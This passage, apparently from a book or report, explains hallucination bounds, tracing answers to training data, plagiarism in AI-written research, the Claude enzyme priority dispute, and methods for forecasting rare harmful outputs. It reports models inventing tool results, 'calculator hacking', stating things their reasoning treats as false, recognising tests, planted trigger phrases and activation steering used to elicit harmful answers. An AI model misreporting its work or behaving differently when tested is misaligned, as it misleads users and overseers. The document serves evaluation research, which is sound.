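Kalai and colleagues derive this result from a broader one, which connects writing true statements to recognising them. They imagine a test made of plausible statements. Half are valid ones, in the proportions in which they occur in the training text, and half are false ones picked at random. A language model can take this test because it assigns a probability to every statement. Let |E| be the number of plausible false statements and |V| the number of valid ones. A statement counts as accepted if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Then

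error rate ≥ 2 × (share of the test that the model gets wrong) − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here the error rate is how often the model writes a false statement. The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is by comparing the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts with their real share of the text. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is normally small after the first stage of training.

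Suppose the text mentions 1,000 people equally often. The model has learned 800 of their birthdays, and the other 200 were not in its training data. With 365 possible dates per person, there are 1,000 true statements and 364,000 false ones, so the formula's threshold is 1/364,000. For each birthday it has learned, the model gives the right date a probability of 1/1,000, which is above the threshold. For each of the others, it spreads the same 1/1,000 over all 365 dates. Each date then gets 1/365,000, just below the threshold, so the model rejects the true date along with the false ones.

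Those 200 true statements are a fifth of the valid half, so the model gets 10% of the test wrong. The model assigns its accepted statements a total probability of 0.8, which matches their real share, so δ is zero. The formula gives a minimum error rate of 20% − 0.27%, or about 19.7%, and the model's actual rate is 19.95%.

### What the bound assumes

Assuming an error-free corpus makes the bound stronger, since mistakes in the corpus would normally produce a worse model, but other assumptions restrict the bound.

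The facts must have no pattern. According to *Innovation* (2026), which extends the original 2023 result, Kalai and Vempala assumed that all statements missing from the corpus were equally likely to be true. They also considered a weaker version, in which the probabilities can differ from the average by a fixed factor. Real facts often have some pattern. A man called Noel is more likely than most to have been born in December, and a model could use this to guess his birthday a little better, though it would still usually be wrong. The spelling of regular plurals follows a pattern almost entirely, so a model can correctly spell a plural it has never seen.

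*Innovation* points out that one form of the 2023 bound weakens as the corpus grows relative to the number of plausible statements missing from it, and eventually guarantees nothing. Kalai and Vempala removed this dependence by adding an assumption about how the probabilities of statements are distributed.

The 20% also assumes that users ask about birthdays in the same proportions as the corpus mentions them, which they don't. Someone who asks only about film stars will see an error rate far below 20%, while someone who asks about their neighbours will see one far above it. This fits the surprise described so far, because the people most likely to get a fabrication are those who ask about things that are hardest to check.

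The main reply is that a model can decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues accept this, noting that a model never makes an error if it always writes "I don't know" or only recites passages from an error-free corpus. But the first stage of training aims to match the range of text in the corpus, which neither of these models does. The bound applies to models that imitate the corpus well, and it doesn't show that a finished chatbot has to fabricate. Later training could teach a model to say that it doesn't know, and Kalai and colleagues cite research which found that a model's internal activity carries signals about how reliable its answers are.

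### Why models keep guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing because of the tests developers use to compare them. Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose two models can each correctly answer 700 of 1,000 questions. One declines to answer the other 300 and scores 700. The other guesses and gets a quarter of them right, so it ranks higher with a score of 775 despite giving 225 false answers.

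If a wrong answer lost one point, the guessing model would score 700 + 75 − 225 = 550 and rank below the cautious one. If a wrong answer loses k points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above k/(1 + k), which is 50% for a penalty of one point and 90% for a penalty of nine. Kalai and colleagues want developers to score the main tests this way. They think adding a few tests for fabrication would do little while all the others reward guessing.

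The incentive to guess is real, but the argument doesn't show how much of a particular chatbot's fabrication comes from it. A model might also guess because it can't tell which of its memories are accurate. Better scoring would help with this only if the signals in the model's internal activity are reliable enough to use.

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, try to prove the much stronger claim that fabrication is inevitable for any model. In their first theorem, they number all possible models and all possible questions, then define the "true" answer to question i as something different from model i's answer. Every model is therefore wrong at least once. Because the true answers are chosen to contradict the models, the theorem shows that no set of models could be right about every imaginable world, but not how often a model is wrong about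 the real one.

Their second theorem, that each model fails on infinitely many questions, has a faulty proof. It assigns question k to model number k mod (k + 1), the remainder after dividing k by k + 1. That remainder is always k, so each model again gets just one question. The proof is easy to repair by assigning questions to models in the order 0, then 0, 1, then 0, 1, 2 and so on, which gives each model infinitely many questions. A third theorem concerns whether a computer program will ever stop running, a question that no procedure can answer for every program. The theorem allows the model to answer only "yes" or "no", but a model that could decline to answer would not have to state anything false.

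### Finding a phrase in the corpus

A direct way to check an answer's origin is to search the training corpus for it. Reading 15 trillion tokens from start to finish for each query would be far too slow, so engineers build an index in advance. Infini-gram, which researchers released in 2024, uses one called a suffix array. It works like this on the five-word corpus "the cat saw the dog":

1. Number the positions of the words from 1 to 5.
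2. For each position, take the text from there to the end. Position 3 gives "saw the dog".
3. Sort the positions by the alphabetical order of these texts, which gives 2, 5, 3, 1, 4, and store that list.

Both texts that begin with "the" are now next to each other at the end of the list. In any corpus, sorting puts all occurrences of a phrase in one unbroken block, however long the phrase is. To find the start of the block, the software looks at the middle of the list, decides whether the phrase comes earlier or later in the alphabet, discards the other half, and repeats. For 15 trillion tokens, this takes about 44 steps, and finding the end of the block takes another 44. The distance between the start and the end is the number of times the phrase occurs. Each position number needs 44 bits, so the list takes up about 83 terabytes, more than the text itself.

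OLMoTrace, a tool from 2025, uses such an index to check whole answers from OLMo, a family of models whose training data is public. Within seconds, it finds stretches of the answer that occur word for word in that data, keeps the longer and more unusual ones, and shows the documents that contain them. A user could check whether a cited title occurs anywhere in the training data. A developer could use the same kind of index to count how often a fact appears, which is the number required for the birthday argument.

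A phrase search does not settle whether an answer is true, copied or new. A match shows that the words were in the corpus, but the model may have produced a common phrase without drawing on any particular document, and the matching document may be wrong. An answer without a match may still be a paraphrase. If GPT-5 had relied on memory for Erdős problem 515, a phrase search would have missed the 1984 paper that solves it, because the paper uses different vocabulary.

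Most users can't search the text their model was trained on. Meta published the weights of Llama 3 but not the training corpus, and the companies behind the leading commercial chatbots publish neither. Only the developers can search the corpora of these models.

### Estimating how much each document mattered

Influence functions are a way to find sources that share no wording with an answer. The question they address is how the probability of the answer would change if training had given slightly more weight to one document. Retraining the model for every document would be impossibly expensive, so researchers estimate the change with calculus:

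influence of document d on answer a ≈ g(a)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(d)

- g(a) is a list with one number for each weight in the model, showing how much a small increase in that weight would raise the log-probability of the answer.
- g(d) is the same list for the document.
- H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the loss on the whole corpus rises when the weights change, so it measures how firmly the rest of the corpus holds each weight in place.

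Suppose a model has two weights and g(a) is (2, 0). Document A has g = (1, 0) and document B has g = (0, 3). If the corpus holds both weights equally firmly, with a value of 1, A's influence is 2 × 1 = 2 and B's is 0. B would change the model more than A, but only through a weight that doesn't affect this answer. If the corpus held the first weight four times as firmly, A's influence would drop to 0.5.

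For the largest Llama 3 model, H would have 405 billion rows and as many columns, or about 1.6 × 10²³ entries, so researchers have to approximate it. They also need g(d) for every document they consider, which takes about as much computation as training on that document again, so scanning the whole corpus would take roughly as much as the original training. Researchers usually choose a smaller set of candidates first, often by looking for shared words, but this can exclude the paraphrased sources the method is supposed to find.

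The method can also give low scores to text that an answer depends on entirely. If a corpus contains 50 copies of a passage, giving one copy slightly more weight barely changes the model, so each copy gets a low score. Scores are also low when an answer rests on thousands of documents that each contribute a little. Anthropic researchers applied an approximate version of the method to large language models in 2023 and found that influence was typically spread over many passages. In such cases, a user who wants to know whom to credit gets a long list of weak candidates. As with phrase search, a document with a high score can still be wrong.

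### Copied ideas in research written by AI

Specialists are still better than software at detecting copied ideas, provided they are looking for them. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 researchers in language technology to examine 50 AI-written research documents. Of these, 36 were newly generated proposals on topics the experts had chosen as their specialities, and 14 were examples that earlier teams had published to demonstrate their systems.

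Earlier studies asked experts to rate novelty, and in the most careful one, experts judged the AI's proposals more novel than people's. Gupta and Pruthi told their experts to assume plagiarism and search for it. The experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (a method that matches one or two earlier papers step by step), with 4 meaning that it combined large parts of two or three earlier works without credit. For each document scored 4 or 5, the researchers emailed the supposed source's authors to ask whether they agreed.

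| Score | Documents with this score | Confirmed by the source's authors |
|---|---|---|
| 5, direct copy | 9 | 7 |
| 4, combined borrowing | 9 | 5 |
| 3, partial overlap | 16 | not systematically checked |
| 2, minor similarity | 14 | not systematically checked |
| 1, original | 2 | not systematically checked |

Of the 50 documents, 12 (24%) were confirmed as plagiarised, or 36% including cases where the authors could not be reached. Confirmed plagiarism was more common in the published examples (five of 14, or 36%) than in the new proposals (seven of 36, or 19%), even though the creators of the published examples had presumably picked them as good work.

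An automatic check had already passed the documents that scored 5. In the system that wrote the new proposals, a model wrote search queries for a database of papers, collected up to 100 results, picked the ten most relevant and compared the proposal with each. This removed only about 1% of proposals, and like any search, it could miss the source. Gupta and Pruthi then had GPT-4o disguise the ideas of 480 real papers and tested several detectors on the results, including the commercial service Turnitin on a sample. They concluded that the detectors were inadequate, even though each disguised proposal had a single source and should have been easier to catch than a mixture of several sources.

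The study measured how often experts found copying when they were looking for it. Nobody gave the same documents to reviewers who weren't looking, so the study doesn't show that ordinary reviewers miss a quarter of such cases. The experts also had limited time and may have missed some sources. They all came from one field, and most were doctoral students or recent graduates. All the documents came from AI systems, so the study doesn't show how many human proposals would fail the same scrutiny. It does show that judgements of novelty depend heavily on whether the reader looks for a source.

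A plagiarism checker's score also doesn't settle whether an answer is copied, because different services often disagree. In 2023, de Wynter, Wang and colleagues ran 75 texts from each of nine models through five online plagiarism services (*An Evaluation on Large Language Model Outputs*). At least one service flagged 80% of the texts, but a majority of the services flagged only 39.8%. Without the prompts taken from famous texts, which invite copying, these figures fell to 58.7% and 25.7%.

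For several of the models, including GPT-4, the kinds of text with more memorised material had fewer factual errors. This makes sense, because a model that repeats a reliable source word for word also repeats its facts. Originality can therefore be a warning sign for users who want accuracy. Telling the models not to copy considerably reduced the amount of text flagged as copied. Some of that reduction may have come from better paraphrasing, which would keep the borrowed idea but make its source harder to find.

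### Google's co-scientist and the borrowed tails

Two disputes over scientific priority show how these checks work in practice. In February 2025, Google presented an "AI co-scientist", a research assistant built on its Gemini models. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, had tried it on a question that his team had spent years answering, before they had published the answer. The question was why the same pieces of DNA, which move between bacteria inside the shells of viruses, turn up in many species of bacteria when most such viruses can infect only a few. Penadés's team had found that the pieces make their own shell and attach it to tails taken from different viruses, and the tail determines which bacteria they can enter.

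Within two days, the system gave this as its leading hypothesis. Penadés was astonished, and news reports said the machine had solved in 48 hours what had taken people a decade. His team's experiments supported the answer, so it wasn't a fabrication, and it couldn't have been copied from their unpublished paper unless that paper had leaked.

But a 2023 paper by the same team had shown that these pieces of DNA steal tails from viruses, and the system had that paper. It still had to infer that the tails could come from viruses that infect other species. Penadés said that the parts of the answer had already been published separately and that the system had put them together. The co-scientist's hypothesis therefore combined known facts, as Swanson did when he linked fish oil to Raynaud's disease, but it required a smaller inference.

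No one was better placed than Penadés to check the answer, but his surprise was still a poor guide to where it came from. He knew the full conclusion was unpublished, so he first looked for a leak. But a paper he had already published made the conclusion easy to guess.

### Claude and the enzyme system

The second dispute is harder to settle. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026) that agents running on its Claude models had found an unknown biological system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Its researchers had asked for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Goel (2026) reports in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* that about 950 agents spent 21 hours on more than 200,000 of these enzymes, narrowed 3,500 candidates to 20, and wrote reports on them.

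One agent noticed an odd pattern in viruses that infect bacteria, a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats next to the gene for one of the enzymes. The arrangement resembled that of CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a widely used gene-editing tool. The agent counted the repeats, measured the gaps between them and searched the scientific literature. Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases.

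A few days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen objected that his team had been studying the same system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude (The Irish Times, *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026). According to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, a Russian account of the New York Times's reporting, Mestre says that he first found the enzymes in 2022 and that his group identified the associated RNA molecules more than a year ago. He adds that they used data from the same 2022 experiment that Anthropic says its AI found on its own. He had uploaded drafts of his dissertation and of a paper on the enzymes to Claude.

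Fabrication is the easiest of the four possibilities to rule out, at least for the basic finding. Anyone can look up the repeats in public DNA databases, and Anthropic's laboratory tests found that the cell turns the row into a series of separate short RNAs. What the system does is still unknown. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota, quoted in Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, points out that the results don't demonstrate gene editing, so Dario Amodei's suggestion that ART may be a new gene-editing mechanism remains unproven.

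Part of the finding was already known, though obscure. According to Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito*, a 2021 article in the Journal of Virology had described an enzyme of this type in a giant virus called MarsHill, along with a stretch of DNA beside it that doesn't code for protein. Anthropic acknowledges that the enzyme was known but claims that Claude was the first to recognise the repeats in that stretch and connect them with a neighbouring gene.

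Claude may have copied this finding from Mestre or made it independently. Mestre told CNN that the two findings are essentially the same. But two groups who look closely at the same DNA should see the same repeats, so the resemblance is weak evidence of copying, as it was for Aletheia's answer to problem 935. A shared mistake or arbitrary choice would be much stronger evidence. If Anthropic's report had repeated an error from Mestre's drafts, coincidence would be a poor explanation, but nobody has reported anything like that.

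Anthropic's evidence about how Claude worked comes from *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, in which Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues report that the agents' transcripts show Claude identifying the system by reading the DNA directly and noticing the unusual repeats. They also link this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. This is good evidence that Claude could see the pattern for itself. It is weaker evidence against a leak, because a model that had learned from someone's drafts that these enzymes deserved a closer look might also read the DNA and notice the repeats. Aletheia's logs had the same limit.

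The company also says it did not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team has no access to them. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports that there is no established evidence that Anthropic used Mestre's work, and Mestre says he cannot demonstrate that it did.

Two tests could give better evidence than these statements. Mestre could pick out distinctive sentences from his drafts, and Anthropic, or an outsider it trusted, could search the training corpus for them. Finding no matches would count against a leak, though the search would miss a paraphrase. Anthropic could also give the same instruction and databases to an older model whose training ended before Mestre uploaded his drafts. If that model also found the repeats, the drafts would not be needed to explain the result. If it didn't find them, the test would prove little, because older models are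 also less capable.

Neither test would show whether people at Anthropic contributed more knowledge and direction than the announcement suggests, which Mestre considers the more likely explanation. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, notes that four of the report's six authors are senior molecular biologists. Checking how much people contributed would require the complete instructions and transcripts, including those of earlier failed attempts.

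Based on public evidence, independent discovery looks more likely than a leak. The pattern was visible in open data, and searching 200,000 enzymes was a reasonable way to find it. Amodei has said that a Stanford team independently described a comparable but distinct system, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. If so, several groups could have made similar discoveries at about the same time, which Finkelstein says is not unusual in science.

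Even then, "new" would mean only "not previously published", which is narrower than what the headlines implied. Anthropic says it knows of no earlier publication describing ART. A literature search could support that claim, but it could not have found Mestre's work, which existed only in unpublished drafts and his private Claude account. Finkelstein expects many scientists to hesitate now before entering unpublished results into these tools, and Mestre is winding down the projects he had worked on with Claude.

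## Estimating how often rare outputs will occur

Before releasing a model, a developer needs to know how often it will give harmful answers that nobody has seen yet. Some of these answers are too rare for ordinary tests to find, but people send chatbots billions of queries a day, so even very rare answers will appear.

The average surprise from the bridge example is a poor guide to how often rare outputs will occur. An answer with a probability of one in a million would surprise an observer by about 20 bits, but because it almost never appears, it adds only 0.00002 bits to the average. A developer could therefore predict a model's answers almost perfectly on average and still be wrong by a factor of a hundred about how often the model does something dangerous.

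### What a clean test rules out

Suppose a developer asks a model 1,000 questions, picked in the same way as users' real questions, and none of the answers is harmful. If the true rate of harmful answers is p, the chance that all 1,000 answers are harmless is (1 − p)^1000. This chance is 5% when p is 0.3%, so the developer can be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than 0.3%. This limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of questions.

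| Trials without a failure | Highest rate still plausible | Failures in a billion queries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 million |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30,000 |
| 10 million | 0.00003% | 300 |

A test with no failures can't show whether the true rate is close to the upper limit, far below it, or zero. A failure with a probability of one in a million per query has only a 0.1% chance of appearing in a test of 1,000 queries, and a 63% chance of appearing at least once in a million queries.

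*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) defines reliability as the probability that a model completes its next n tasks without a failure, given how often each task comes up in use. If the failure rate is one in a million, that probability is 99.995% for someone who asks 50 questions and practically zero for a company whose chatbot answers a billion.

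Measuring a small failure rate takes many more trials than establishing an upper bound on it. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, calculate that a developer would need about 10 million answers to measure a rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate.

Most safety tests also collect only one or a few answers per question, so they miss much of the variation that comes from sampling. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five small models 313 harmful requests, without tricks to get around the models' safety training. With sampling off, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With sampling on and 10,000 answers per request, Llama 3.1 gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them and Qwen2.5 to 63.9%.

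An automated judge decided which answers were harmful, and its mistakes could account for some of the increase. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would raise at least one false alarm for 63% of requests. But the same judge found harmful answers from another model, Olmo 3, for only 17.9% of the requests, so it can't have wrongly flagged more than about one in 50,000 of that model's harmless answers. Unless the judge was much less accurate on the other models' answers, most of the increase is real.

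### Forecasting the worst query

By asking a question many times, developers can distinguish a query that almost never causes trouble from one that does so one time in a hundred, which they can't do from a single clean answer. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this information to predict what will happen with far more queries than they tested. They define a query's elicitation probability, p, as the chance that asking it once produces a specified behaviour.

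The method has four steps:

1. Take a test set of, say, 1,000 queries and estimate p for each.
2. Turn each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. The score rises with p. It is −2.63 for a probability of one in a million and 0.37 for one in two.
3. Take the ten highest scores. The highest belongs to the worst query in 1,000, and the tenth highest is roughly what we would expect from the worst query in 100. Plot the scores against log n, where 1/n is the share of queries that score at least as high, and fit a straight line.
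4. Extend the line to a larger n, read off the score, and turn it back into a probability with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

In an invented example, the worst query in 100 has a 0.000001 probability of producing the rare output, and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 0.0001. Extending a line through these two points gives the forecasts in the last three rows.

| Number of queries | −log p for the worst query | Score | Probability for the worst query |
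|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.82 | −2.63 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 9.21 | −2.22 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 6.14 | −1.81 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 4.09 | −1.41 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.73 | −1.00 | 6.5% |

Each tenfold increase in queries raises the score by the same amount, which multiplies −log p by two thirds. A developer whose test queries each had at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing the behaviour would therefore expect at least one of 100,000 users' queries to produce it about 1 time in 60.

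The case for a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used to forecast record floods and similar events. For many kinds of random quantity, the largest value in a big sample follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel distribution, for which the line in step 3 is nearly straight at high scores. They motivate this choice by analogy with the scaling laws for a model's loss, but they don't prove that elicitation probabilities must follow a Gumbel distribution.

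The forecast depends heavily on a few queries. If the worst query in 1,000 had a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.0001, the line would give 18% for the worst in 100,000. At 0.00001, it would give 0.03%. Fitting ten points instead of two makes the forecast steadier, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that it remains sensitive to which queries are in the test set.

### How accurate the forecasts were

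To test the method, Jones and colleagues used an AI model to write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous subjects. They made forecasts using 100 to 1,000 of these queries and compared them with the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them.

The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give developers false confidence. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten, underestimated the probability more than twice as often.

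The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining forecasts must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. So the method is usually roughly right but sometimes very wrong, and a developer can't know in advance which forecasts are the bad ones.

In most of these tests, p was the probability that the model would write one particular sentence, which researchers can calculate from its token probabilities without sampling any answers. But a differently worded sentence can give a user the same information. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling at least 100 answers to each query and counting how many contained a key piece of information. The forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average, but they extended to at most 10,000 queries.

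The method can also forecast the chance that a behaviour appears anywhere in a deployment. If the queries have probabilities p₁ to pₙ, this is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

If 100,000 queries each have a one in 50,000 chance of producing a bad output, running each of them once has an 86% chance of producing at least one. Yet someone who tried any one of those queries a hundred times would almost certainly see nothing wrong.

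These estimates assume that users' queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that people trying to misuse a model will change their approach when it fails, and that other users will find new uses for a more capable model. They suggest running small trials with real users to get a representative sample, though these trials can't account for later changes.

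In their tests, they also forecast for at most about a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a factor of a million, which is twice as far on a logarithmic axis, though they think forecasting for billions of queries would take only slightly more extrapolation on their graph.

### Measuring small probabilities with fewer trials

Forecasting rare outputs requires good estimates of small probabilities. Importance sampling, a standard statistical technique, provides them by deliberately making failures more common in the sample and then correcting the estimate for the increase.

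Suppose a question contains one of 100 fractions, each equally likely, and a model gets it wrong 1% of the time with one of these fractions and never with the others. The overall failure rate is 0.01%, so 1,000 random questions would produce a failure only about one time in ten. If a researcher uses the troublesome fraction in half of the questions, 1,000 questions will produce about five failures. Each failure counts as 0.02 of a failure, because the researcher used that fraction 50 times as often as it would appear in random questions. The estimated failure rate is 5 × 0.02/1,000, or 0.01%.

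Kim and colleagues found that real failures can be almost this concentrated. They turned school arithmetic problems into templates with variable names and numbers, and took the majority answer from repeated attempts to filter out most chance errors. In one template, about a juggler's golf balls, 82% of the failures by gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, involved the fraction 2/7. It calculated 2/7 of 84 as 12 instead of 24. Another model failed mainly when a recipe called for one cup of water, because it started converting cups to teaspoons.

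Their software looks for such values automatically. It tries random questions, shifts towards the values that appeared in the failures, and repeats. Random testing needed 156 times as many answers in the best case, but less than four times as many for one model and template. If the first rounds produce no failures, the software has nothing to shift towards. Kim and colleagues left out the combinations of model and template where failures were too rare to measure.

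Angell and colleagues apply the technique to answers instead of questions. They add a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity that makes the model more likely to comply with harmful requests, and sample answers from this altered version. They weight each harmful answer by the original model's probability of writing it, divided by the altered model's probability of writing it. Their estimates agreed with direct counts and required 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

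Direct counts of 10,000 answers can't confirm probabilities much below one in 10,000, so estimates such as one in a million remain unchecked. The method also requires the model's weights, so for most commercial chatbots only the developer can use it.

Because these estimates take less computation, Angell and colleagues could test how much the wording of a request matters. They had a model write 25 rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests, without trying to trick the target models. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19% with the worst rewording. An elicitation probability therefore applies only to one exact wording, and a test set with a single version of each request would miss much of the risk.

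They also used estimates for 30% of the rewordings to predict the worst case among the other 70%, and the predictions were accurate. But this is much easier than what Jones and colleagues attempted, because the unseen set was only a little more than twice as large as the measured set.

### Replaying old conversations

A forecast needs queries like those that users will send. Companies that already run a chatbot have many of these in its past conversations. In July 2026, OpenAI researchers described a way to use them, called deployment simulation, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026).

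Researchers take a random sample of conversations with the current model, with identifying details removed, and cut each one off after one of the user's messages. The new model then writes the next reply. Another model checks each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as harassment, helping with a crime, or claiming to have finished a task it hasn't. The share of replies that show a behaviour is the forecast of how often the new model will produce it. After release, the researchers apply the same grader to real conversations and compare the results with the forecasts.

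The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. The researchers tested forecasts for the last three releases. For GPT-5.4, they fixed the final forecasts after its release but before looking at the real results. They used only conversations from people who allow OpenAI to use their data, and left out business accounts, programming tools and conversations with attached files.

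The researchers compared the simulation with an existing OpenAI test made of "challenging prompts", past conversations that had made a model misbehave. They used each method to predict whether a behaviour would become more or less common with the new model. Among behaviours whose real rate changed by at least half, the simulation got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and the challenging prompts in 7 of 13 (54%). With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the challenging prompts in 16.

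Three of the six wrong predictions from the challenging prompts concerned support for extremism, and they show that a test with no failures can miss large relative changes in real use. No model gave an unsafe answer to any of those prompts, so the test predicted no change each time. In real use, the rate of unsafe answers rose about 18-fold from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, fell by more than half with GPT-5.2 and then rose more than fivefold with GPT-5.4. Even at its highest, it was under 5 replies in 100,000.

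### Where the simulation went wrong

Predicting the rate itself proved harder than predicting the direction. The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of a tool | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
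| Support for extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Stating facts that its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking is when a model uses its web browser to do a sum while acting as if it had searched for information. The forecast of how often GPT-5.4 would do this was 21 times too low, the largest error for that model. Assuming the same rate as GPT-5.2 would have been off by a factor of only three.

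The researchers had preregistered a comparison with this "no change" forecast. They scored each forecast by how surprising the real results were under it, on average. This is the cross-entropy from the bridge example, here with two possible outcomes (a reply shows the behaviour or doesn't). The simulation did better on 11 of the 20 behaviours but slightly worse overall. If it had no real advantage, a result at least this favourable to it would occur by chance about 66% of the time (p = 0.66).

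The simulation can still be useful. The rates of nine of the 20 behaviours changed little between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and a forecast of no change is hard to improve on for those. The other 11 rates changed by at least half, and the simulation came closer to the real rate than the no-change forecast did on eight of them. Developers most need to know about these large changes, but nobody knows beforehand which behaviours will change that much.

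The score also gives the most weight to common behaviours, so the forecast for facts that the model's own reasoning treats as untrue, which was 2.5 times too low, hurt the simulation's total more than the 21-fold error on calculator hacking. Without the category for untrue facts, the simulation would have beaten the no-change forecast in total, but this is weak evidence because it depends on dropping a category after seeing the results.

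To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay real conversations between users and GPT-5.4. Because the users' messages were the same as in the original conversations, any difference from the real rates had to come from the simulation itself. The simulation was the main source of the largest errors. They estimate that without this problem, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect that the replays ran on different software from the live chatbot, and say they have since fixed this.

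Tools are harder to reproduce than text. A model that edits files or sends messages can't be run on live systems before its release, so another model has to simulate the tools' responses. In a test on OpenAI's own programming work, a model that compared real and simulated sessions mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. When the simulator had the original session, the right version of the code, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services, the rate rose to 49.5%, about the 50% expected from guessing.

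Replaying real conversations also makes it harder for models to recognise that they are being tested, which they can often do in ordinary tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether transcripts came from tests or from real use, it identified at least 98.9% of transcripts from each kind of traditional test, but mistook only about 5% of real conversations for tests. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, passing that test reveals little about how it treats users.

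Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts made by replaying WildChat conversations were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The graders in that comparison could read the models' private reasoning, which outsiders usually can't. When graders couldn't read it, the average error on behaviours that depend on that reasoning rose from 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference could be due to chance.

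### What each method would miss

A replay can show a behaviour only if that behaviour occurs in the sample. Williams and colleagues calculate that, with about 700,000 conversations from GPT-5.4, they would almost certainly notice any new behaviour that occurs in at least one reply in 35,000. This assumes that the auditing software always catches a behaviour that appears at least ten times. A behaviour slightly rarer than one in 35,000 could still occur more than 28,000 times in a billion replies.

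Their software found no new behaviour in real GPT-5.4 conversations. It would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, where that behaviour first appeared, but this is only one example, and the behaviour was fairly common. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would have less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million.

Whether a method will find a failure depends on how rare the failure is and on whether any query can cause it or only a few. For example, a hypothetical chatbot could fail in three ways. It has a one-in-a-million chance of insulting the user, whatever the question. It always gives a dangerous dose for one unusual combination of medicines, which one query in a million asks about. It also writes gibberish after a planted phrase, like the one in Souly and colleagues' experiment, but nobody has typed the phrase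 yet.

| Method | Random insult | Wrong dose | Planted phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 queries, asked once each | 0.1% chance of seeing it | 0.1% chance | No chance |
| Tail forecast from 1,000 queries | Can forecast it, if researchers can measure probabilities that small | 0.1% chance of including the query | No chance |
| Replay of 700,000 conversations | 50% chance of at least one case | 50% chance of at least one case | No chance |

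The wrong dose example shows a weakness in the tail forecast. The method works when risk rises gradually from ordinary queries to bad ones, because the ten worst queries in the test then hint at how risky the worse ones outside it are. If one query in a million always fails and the rest are perfectly safe, a test that misses it contains no hint of the failure, and a line through the test scores will predict continued safety.

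Real failures probably fall between the insult and the wrong dose. The rewordings of the request about xenophobia suggest a gradual rise, while the arithmetic errors with 2/7 were closer to a sudden one.

### Searching for behaviours nobody has listed

To find the planted phrase, a developer has to look for queries that nobody has sent. People have traditionally done this by hand, which is called red teaming, but it is slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly use models instead. In Petri, a widely used tool, one model invents a situation and plays the user and the surrounding software, the model under test responds, and a third model judges the conversation.

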